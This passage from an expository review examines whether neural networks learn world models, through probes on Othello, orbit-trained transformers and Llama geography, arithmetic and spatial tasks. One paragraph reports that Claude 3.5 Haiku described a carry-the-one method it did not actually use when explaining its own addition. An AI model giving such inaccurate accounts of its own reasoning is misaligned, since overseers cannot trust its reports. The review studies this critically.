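A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states get the same random label half the time. The published D-IB scores go up to 0.99, so they must be on another scale. Vafa and colleagues describe that scale inconsistently. The caption to their main results says that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An appendix says that 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing, but then adds that large values mean a stronger bias towards the state.

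The caption is almost certainly right. With only 10 examples, a network will often give every input the same answer, which should raise R-IB and lower D-IB. The published scores move in those directions when the number of examples falls from 100 to 10. The paper gives no formula for the rescaling, but the simplest one that fits the caption is 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. The invented example would then score 0.5 on R-IB and 0.75 on D-IB. A network that guessed at random would score 0 and 1, and one that always gave the same answer would score 1 and 0, so the two scores need to be read together.

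### Results on the line and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next token in walks of 100 moves and in Othello games. The networks were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (a plain RNN and an LSTM), and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2) that also carry a running state from one token to the next. As a baseline, they fine-tuned untrained networks in the same way. Each cell gives the untrained score, then the trained one.

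| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

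If the rescaling formula above is correct, the scores correspond to the following rates of agreement. On the line, the trained transformer gave equal predictions to 74% of pairs in the same position and 66% of pairs in different positions. The LSTM's rates were 89% and 54%, and the ideal rates are 100% and 50%. The transformer's predictions therefore depended only slightly on position, although its top next-token prediction was always legal. Perfect legality is easy to achieve on this task because the token ⊥ is legal everywhere, so a program that always predicted ⊥ would also score 100%.

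All the networks did well on lines with few positions and worse as the number of positions grew, and the transformer was consistently the weakest. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), which describes the walker as a frog that calls out its jumps between lily pads, attributes the decline to additional dimensions, but the experiment added positions to a single line.

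In Othello, training seems to have made the transformer worse. Its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell, so it became less likely to give different boards different predictions. This is surprising given the earlier evidence that transformers trained on Othello represent the board almost perfectly and use it to choose moves. MIT describes the models as bad at inferring the arrangement of the pieces, but the probe only measures which information a network uses when it is fine-tuned. The activations of a network that represents the board also contain traces of which moves were played and in what order, and a network learning 100 random labels may use those traces instead of the board.

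In ordinary games, two lists of moves rarely lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A learner could therefore pass the test by checking for reordered lists. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that contain the same moves in different orders and end in the same board, along with the shorter beginnings of those openings. The result therefore covers a small family of early positions and is weak evidence about the middle of a game.

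### Do the scores predict anything useful?

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions whose answers depend only on the board: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Training on next moves improved all five kinds of network on all three questions. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on the first, from 86% to 97% on the second, and from 97% to nearly 100% on the third.

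These gains are hard to reconcile with the transformer's scores on the probe, which did not improve with training. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report a strong relation between the two tests. They summarise the probe by the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and find that it correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They don't report whether each correlation is positive or negative.

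The published scores give correlations of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 across all ten networks, trained and untrained. These match the reported sizes, but the negative signs mean that a higher ratio went with worse answers. The untrained RNN strongly affects these correlations because its D-IB of 0.99 makes the denominator tiny and gives it by far the highest ratio. But the correlations are still around −0.6 to −0.7 among the five trained networks alone. Higher R-IB by itself goes with better accuracy, with correlations of about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 across the ten networks.

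The problem is D-IB, which is high for a network whose answers are close to random. The paper's own numbers therefore don't support the claim that the combined measure predicts success on new tasks, though the narrower claim about respecting state has some support.

The scores also depend on how the network is fine-tuned. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Changing the number of training steps from 10 to 500 made much less difference. These choices are arguably part of what is being tested, since Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm. On that definition, a single pair of scores describes the network together with one fine-tuning procedure. The fall in R-IB still counts against a bias towards the board, because a learner that grouped games by their boards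 would keep a high R-IB however many examples it received.

### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks don't group inputs by state, they may group them by something coarser. Vafa and colleagues proposed the next-token partition, which groups states that allow the same next tokens. On the five-position line, it has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. In Othello, it groups all boards with the same legal moves.

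Part of the evidence comes from fine-tuning networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. A disc of the wrong colour doesn't change which moves are legal if it isn't on a line that determines whether a move is legal.

To test this more generally, they split the pairs of different states used for D-IB into pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. A network that merged states with the same legal moves would distinguish the first kind less often.

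| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The difference is in the predicted direction in every case, and Vafa and colleagues report that it is statistically significant for all the networks. The success on short lines fits the same explanation, because the legal moves identify the position exactly on a line of two or three positions. TaxiGPT's similar codes for intersections with the same legal turns are also consistent with it.

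But the networks tend to merge such states only partly. Complete merging would give a score of 0 for pairs with the same moves, and the lowest score in the table is 0.46. The result for the line could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the network separates nearby positions less well. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are next to each other, so pairs with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than boards chosen at random. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing equally similar pairs, some with matching legal moves and some without.

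### A transformer trained on orbits

In the most widely discussed use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravitation that also apply to cannonballs and tides.

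They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each sequence lists the positions of all the bodies at intervals of either a week or six months, and its first token indicates which. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), so each position becomes a pair of bin numbers. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

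The predictions were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new systems. Planets move little in a week, so that figure alone would not be impressive, but the network also did far better than a rule that repeats the last position. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and still about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously, so two moments almost never share a state exactly. Vafa and colleagues therefore generalised the probe from equality to similarity. Their measure, *extrapolative predictability*, is higher when the fine-tuned copies treat two inputs $x$ and $x'$ more alike:

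$$I(x, x') = -\min_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\widehat{m}_D(x)),\, \widehat{m}_D(x')\big)\big]$$

The formula applies the best function $h$ from an allowed set to the prediction for one input, then uses the loss $\ell$ to measure how far the result is from the prediction for the other input. The orbit test allowed no transformation and used the squared difference as the loss. If one fine-tuned copy predicts 2.0 and 2.1 for two inputs and another predicts 0.5 and 0.3, the average squared difference is 0.025, and the predictability is −0.025.

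They then calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The tasks were 100 random linear functions of the state, with 100 examples each. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, pairs of inputs that are similar for one will be similar for the other, and a plot of the two quantities will follow the diagonal. The plot was far from the diagonal. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

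### Five laws of gravitation

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, giving it the true answer at 1% of the points. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that copied the answers from the two most similar known states did well, so the labels were enough for a learner that had access to the state.

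They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to the results. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Applied to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time. Applied to five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies, it found five different formulas, including

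$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right) \qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$$

The five formulas are good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law from the fine-tuning data, but they don't show that it extrapolates as if it were constructing a different law for each sample, as Vafa and colleagues conclude. All five samples came from the predictions of a single fine-tuned network on one set of test systems, so there was only one function from orbits to forces. If no short formula describes that function, the search will return whatever happens to fit each sample best. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so these formulas hardly vary.

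The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received the planets' masses, which the network had no way to work out from the orbits. A light planet follows the same path around its star whatever its mass, so although the simulated masses ranged over a factor of 10,000, they barely affected the positions. In world-model terms, part of the supposed state was not a function of the input. Vafa and colleagues eased the problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. A learner could in principle infer the missing constant from those forces.

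A further experiment avoided most of this difficulty by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, both of which visibly move around their common centre. Their distances from that centre give the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The network still did badly on the probe, and the search returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, but was not told that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Newton's law had certainly appeared many times in their training data, so they failed because they did not recognise where it applied.

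### Coordinates that the network has to discover

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer failed because of how it represented positions, which has little to do with physics. When a researcher divides space into bins, each bin gets its own vector of random numbers. These vectors don't show that bin 3,500 lies between bins 3,499 and 3,501, so the network has to learn how the bins are arranged during training.

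Liu and colleagues examined the vectors in the embedding matrix of the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, which makes this one of the rare comparisons that reads weights directly. The best linear function of the vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86 in both directions. When they plotted the recovered coordinates for points on a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds. They call this a "deal breaker" because computing the distance to the sun requires accurate positions.

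That conclusion is too strong. The token identifies the bin exactly, and the network could hardly predict positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 if later layers had no accurate information about them. The network may store coordinates in a non-linear form, as the addition networks store numbers on circles, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their measurement still gives a plausible reason why a new task that depends on distance would be hard to learn from a few examples.

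They studied the remedy on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the unexplained share of the variation in the coordinates followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, adding data gave diminishing returns, and reducing the number of bins helped much more.

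Another remedy is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors feed back into later predictions, so the simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates beat those with bins at every amount of data tested.

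### Ellipses or forces, depending on the context

Even the improved networks did not represent forces accurately until Liu and colleagues limited how far back they could look. A Newtonian calculation needs only the current position and the previous one, which together give the velocity. They trained networks on the same orbits with contexts of different lengths, from 2 positions to 100, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities:

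- **Newtonian:** the strength of the force and its components in the two directions.
- **Keplerian:** the lengths of the two axes of the ellipse, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

| Context | Forces, $R^2$ | Ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

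Networks with intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context network predicted better, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. Selecting networks by their predictions would therefore favor the Keplerian network over the one with more Newtonian internal representations.

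Limiting the context to two positions is a mild restriction on the architecture, but it gives the network much of the answer. In this system, the current and previous positions amount to the Newtonian state. The network did not have to discover which parts of the past matter, because the experimenters had already removed the rest.

### What the linear probes can show

The evidence that these networks compute forces is that a linear probe can decode the forces from them. Liu and colleagues did not edit the forces to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They also did not fine-tune their networks on force labels, which Vafa and colleagues had done with theirs.

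For the components of the force, there is a further problem that neither paper discusses. The horizontal acceleration is roughly the change in horizontal velocity per unit of time, so for short steps of length $\Delta t$

$$F_x \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

for a planet of unit mass. The right-hand side is a linear combination of the network's two inputs and its correct output. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with the step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, a planet at $x = 1$ has neighbouring positions at $x = 0.9801$. The formula gives −0.997, and the true value is −1. Any network that predicts the next position well and keeps its inputs in linear form would therefore let a probe recover $F_x$ on such an orbit, however it arrived at the prediction.

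The force components may count as "learned" by the criteria that Li and colleagues proposed, because they are not a linear function of the inputs alone. The case for calling them "emergent" is much weaker, because they can be approximately calculated from the inputs and the output together. This shortcut probably can't explain the whole score of 0.999. On the smallest and most elongated orbits in the data, the planet swings past the sun in a fraction of one step, and the formula becomes very inaccurate where the force is greatest.

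The strength of the force is better evidence. Rotating an orbit by half a turn reverses the sign of every coordinate but leaves the strength unchanged. A linear function of the coordinates would change sign, apart from a constant term, so it can't match the strength, even if it includes the output. The network must therefore have computed the strength non-linearly. This is still less than Newton's law, because every orbit in the data has a sun of the same mass and the force depends only on the distance.

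A similar check applies to the ellipses, because the average position over a complete orbit is a linear function of the positions and equals the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector multiplied by −1.5 times half the length of the long axis. For the range of orbits that Liu and colleagues used, this average alone would predict the vector's components with an $R^2$ of about 0.89. The axis lengths, like the strength of the force, can't be obtained this way, so they are the more convincing part of the Keplerian result. A probe on the raw coordinates, with and without the correct next position, would show how much of each score the coordinates leave unexplained.

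Even a perfect score would apply to only a single moment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They used the true state as the representation and added noise to the rule that updates it. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, although the predicted motion was wrong and control of the pole got worse. They propose also requiring that predicting from an encoded state give the same result as letting the real system move and encoding its new state. Nobody has applied that condition to the orbit networks.

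### Later tests of force learning

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated the force experiment with a transformer of almost the same size, trained on 100,000 single-planet orbits. They fine-tuned it with 25 known forces per orbit and scored its predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random directions. Over eight planets and two time intervals, the ordinary transformer scored 0.34. This supports the original finding. The result also doesn't depend on the unknown masses, because the force always points towards the star.

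Describing the planet's movement relative to its star during training raised the score to 0.37. Adding a task that rewarded the network for predicting how its own activations would change as the planet moved raised it to 0.54. That was the highest score among nine versions, but it comes from one training run, and their ranking could change with another.

When Christou and colleagues trained the transformer to predict angular momentum as well, its forecasts improved but its forces did not. The median error of its orbits over five runs fell from 0.18 to 0.13 square astronomical units, while the average direction score stayed at 0.29.

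They also added a second planet that exerted no force on the first, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. The ordinary transformer's squared error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to 197. Some increase is understandable because the transformer had trained only on systems with one planet, but a predictor that calculated each planet's motion from the star's pull would have been unaffected.

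### Two descriptions of the same orbit

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions both fit the data that Liu and colleagues used. Four numbers specify the state of a planet moving in a plane around a sun of known mass. They can be its two coordinates and two velocity components, or the size, elongation and orientation of its ellipse and its place on that ellipse. Either set determines the whole future orbit, and each can be calculated from the other, except that a perfect circle has no orientation.

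Under the definition of a world model as a state space and a state map, these are therefore the same world model with different names for the states. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish Kepler's model from Newton's. The general form of the probe can, but only because the experimenter chooses which functions of the state count as simple. Vafa and colleagues chose linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. A network whose activations encoded the ellipse linearly would learn those functions poorly from 100 examples and score badly, even if it had lost no information about the state. Nobody has yet checked whether the original transformer is such a network, since Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in networks they had trained themselves.

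When an orbit stops being an ellipse, for instance because a second heavy body passes nearby, the parameters of the old ellipse no longer determine where the planet will go, but Newton's description still works if the new force is added. Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian networks would perform better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they did not test it. Christou and colleagues varied the elongation of the orbits and the mass of the star, but every orbit in those tests was still an ellipse.

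## Language models: geography, arithmetic and described situations

Someone could write down what counts as a state for the boards, street maps and orbits discussed so far, but no single list of states covers the cities, sums, families and much else described in a large language model's training text. Researchers instead pick a fragment for which they have an independent record of the right answers. An atlas gives the coordinates of cities, arithmetic gives the result of every sum, and an experimenter who invents a story knows where everything in it is. A match in one fragment supports at most the claim that the model has a local world model, meaning one that covers that fragment.

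### Latitude and longitude

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates. The table gives the $R^2$ on names not used to fit the probe.

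| What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, whole world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

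Non-linear probes did hardly any better, reaching 0.926 on the world map with the largest model.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might record only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn to put every French place in the middle of France, and the geometry would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of places whose predictions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give a share of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark regard as weak evidence that the model itself represents position.

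Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a rule placing everything at the average position of its country would get an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 models. A high $R^2$ on this dataset is therefore little evidence that a model represents location more finely than by country.

### What word co-occurrence already supplies

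The map might also be present in the text before any network processes it. Neighbouring places share languages, climates and institutions, so their names tend to appear near the same words. A static word embedding records this by giving each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur around it in a large body of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of co-occurrence, a linear probe can recover coordinates in space or time from such vectors, and it confirms the predicted pattern on Wikipedia. The researchers also deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, and the surrounding words were still enough to place eleven months in a circle in calendar order (the analysis left out May).

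The obvious control is to run the same probe on static vectors for the same names. Barenholtz did this on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places with two kinds of static vector. One is the average of the vectors for the words in a name, so it is identical for two towns called Springfield. The other is the vector for a place's Wikipedia article, so it is already specific to that place. The table covers 5,984 places that have an article vector.

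| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone cannot distinguish a map from word associations. The results support this, but the comparison in the table depends heavily on the measure. The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on $R^2$, yet Pythia's typical error is half as large. A few very large misses lower $R^2$ sharply, while greater precision barely raises it.

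Barenholtz also says that every representation orders places poorly within countries. The low correlations are partly due to the probe, which reduces its error most by getting the country right. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the averaged word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to contain some fine-grained geography that these static vectors lack, although a richer record of word associations might capture it.

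None of the probes could extend the map to a continent missing from their training data. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2-7B was 152.5 degrees.

Barenholtz suggests testing models on places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would imply. Another option is to intervene on the model, as Gurnee and Tegmark did on a small scale. They found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the start of a sentence saying that a particular work "was written in 19", and holding the neuron at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. For places, they only switched neurons off. Switching off one of these neurons had its largest effect on sentences such as one describing Mount Etna as among the tallest active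 volcanoes in Europe, where the model became much worse at predicting "Europe". They did not move a city along the probe's directions and check whether the model's answers about distances changed to match, so almost all the evidence for a world map comes from decoding.

### Above, below and behind

An invented layout avoids part of the co-occurrence problem, because the model can't have learned that layout from its training data. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) fed sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because each sentence names the relation.

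Tehenan and colleagues also claim that the relations form a coordinate system, in which the vector for "diagonally above and to the right" is roughly the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the full activations, the sums pointed on average 66.7° away from the vectors they should have matched. The difference fell to 6.0° when the researchers kept only the few dimensions that best captured the relations. The close match therefore holds in a small part of the activations, which they selected because it separates the relations.

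The researchers added the direction for one relation to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. In 100 attempts per relation, the answer matched the added direction every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The directions clearly affect some answers, but perhaps only by making a particular word more likely. A more demanding test would ask about a relation the text doesn't state. If the text puts a book to the left of the cup, an intervention that moves the cup should also change the answer about where the book is relative to the table.

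The failure with "behind" resembles a problem found in other work on steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little effect on what the model does next. Restricting the probes to directions with larger effects improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and the probes still detected the concepts about as well.

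An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used tasks in which the model has to infer the layout by combining several relations, imagining a change of viewpoint, or following a list of movements. Probes did much worse on these tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the best $R^2$ in their results table was 0.38 for relative positions, 0.46 for the position after the last movement, and about zero for orientation. (For one model, the final-position figure is 0.25 in the text and 0.40 in the table.) They report that interventions on this information can influence the answers, but that the models integrate it only weakly into their final predictions.

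Llama-3-8B answered at most 4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although its activations were about as easy to decode as Qwen's. That score is well below what guessing would achieve, so the model probably wasn't answering in the required format. The low score therefore isn't good evidence that the model has the answer and fails to use it.

Some researchers draw conclusions about a model's internal representations from its errors alone. *SpatialText* (2026) tested language models on descriptions of real rooms and found persistent mistakes, such as a tendency to put the bed in the north. It takes these as a sign that current language models do not construct verifiable internal spatial models. This inference is risky because one of the taxi networks gave wrong turns even though its activations represented nearly every intersection in Manhattan.

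### Sums without carrying

For arithmetic, the network can be compared with a well-known procedure. To add 36 and 59 on paper, one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9, so the answer is 95. The carried 1 is the only information from the ones column that is used in the tens column, so it would be a natural state to look for in the network.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They studied two sizes of Llama-3 and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without extra training on arithmetic. They patched activations one component at a time to find which parts of each network affected the answer.

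When Llama-3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position. The MLP layers from about the middle of the network onwards then build up the answer there. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of these later MLP layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high performance.

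Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. Many weak rules can still single out one answer. In an invented example, again using 226 − 68, a rule favouring 150 to 180 and a rule favouring answers that end in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule favouring 140 to 165 leaves only 158, the correct answer.

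The evidence for this account includes interventions as well as matches between neurons and rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched the rules for a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

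Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and say that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The line between heuristics and an algorithm is no sharper here than it was for Othello. McCracken and colleagues also describe networks that add modulo 59 as using overlapping rough sortings that together identify one number, but they call that an algorithm. The rules found in Llama-3-8B differ more clearly from carrying in their range, since they cover numbers up to 1,000, while carrying works for numbers of any length. Llama-3-8B also receives 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that receives one digit at a time might work differently.

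In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The training text contains many such explanations by people, and a model can learn to reproduce them without using the method. A researcher who relied on the model's explanation and looked for a carried digit would have been looking for the wrong state. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that deleting the two dimensions that could control the carry in Llama-3.1-8B left addition almost as accurate as before.

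### Beakers and families

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examined whether language models track the state of a described situation as it changes over the course of a text. One of its two datasets, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions that alter them. If the first beaker holds two units of green liquid and someone drains one, one unit remains, although the text does not state this. The other dataset came from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games in which objects move around a fixed set of rooms.

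The probes could recover the current facts about each beaker or object in both language models tested. This success came mostly from the models' earlier training on ordinary text, and little came from fine-tuning on the two datasets. The researchers also reported that editing the representations changed the generated text in predictable ways, so their claim doesn't rest on decoding alone.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) report much more detailed interventions. They tested 11 openly available models, with 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on short descriptions of families, orderings and other relations. In a typical text, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They could still do this when random three-letter strings replaced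 the names, so the answers can't depend on which names tend to occur together.

To find out how the models store these relations, Qin and colleagues combined activations from two texts. The second text has the same form, with Daisy, Eve and Fiona in place of Alice, Beth and Carol. They replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those from the first mention of Eve, then asked the models about Eve.

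If the model attaches a fact such as "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, the transplanted activations should include that fact. If it stores the name separately from the place in the family, Eve should take over Beth's place, and her mother should be Alice. Gemma-3-27B's answers matched the second prediction, and it also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and that Carol was Alice's granddaughter. The same pattern appeared in every model and kind of relation tested, provided that the model could do the task.

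Names and places in the family also combine by addition. The researchers recorded vectors for the same name in two different places and subtracted one from the other. When they added and subtracted this difference in another text, two people exchanged places. This is good evidence that the models use a structured description of the situation. The models mostly store separate links between pairs of people, rather than a complete family tree, and combine them when a question requires it. A single map of everyone's position would therefore be the wrong kind of state to compare with the activations.

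### A grid that the model represents but doesn't use

A model can also form a representation of a layout while reading and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" if a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response.

The researchers assigned an unrelated common word to each point of a hidden grid or line and gave each model a long sequence of these words. For grids, the sequence followed a random walk, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. For lines, it consisted of random pairs of neighbours. As in earlier work, the activations gradually came to reflect the hidden layout, so that words close together on the grid had similar vectors. The models were OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3.

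In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when they continued the sequence directly, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few intervening tokens. The layout was equally clear in their activations in both cases.

The second experiment required the models to use the layout for something new:

1. Present the sequence of words.
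2. Give up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word by the one two steps below it on the grid.
3. Ask for the result of applying the rule to another word.

The best results on grids were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid, for rules that moved one or two steps down. Simple strategies would do almost as well. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the given word would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so picking one of the remaining three at random would also be right a third of the time.

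The models could do much better when Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, and some then scored above 75% on the small grid. Their main difficulty was therefore with the layout they had inferred. This may be because the words' vectors reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule, where the models needed it, than during the walk.

Lepori and colleagues did not edit the grid in the activations, so their claim that it is inert rests on decoding combined with the models' poor answers. The models' success in continuing the sequence doesn't show that they used the grid for that task either. A model could name a valid next word by repeating one that had followed the current word earlier. The co-occurrence objection also applies on a small scale, because neighbours on the grid are exactly the words that appear next to each other in the text. A model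 that makes the vectors of such words more alike would produce a grid whether or not it used one.

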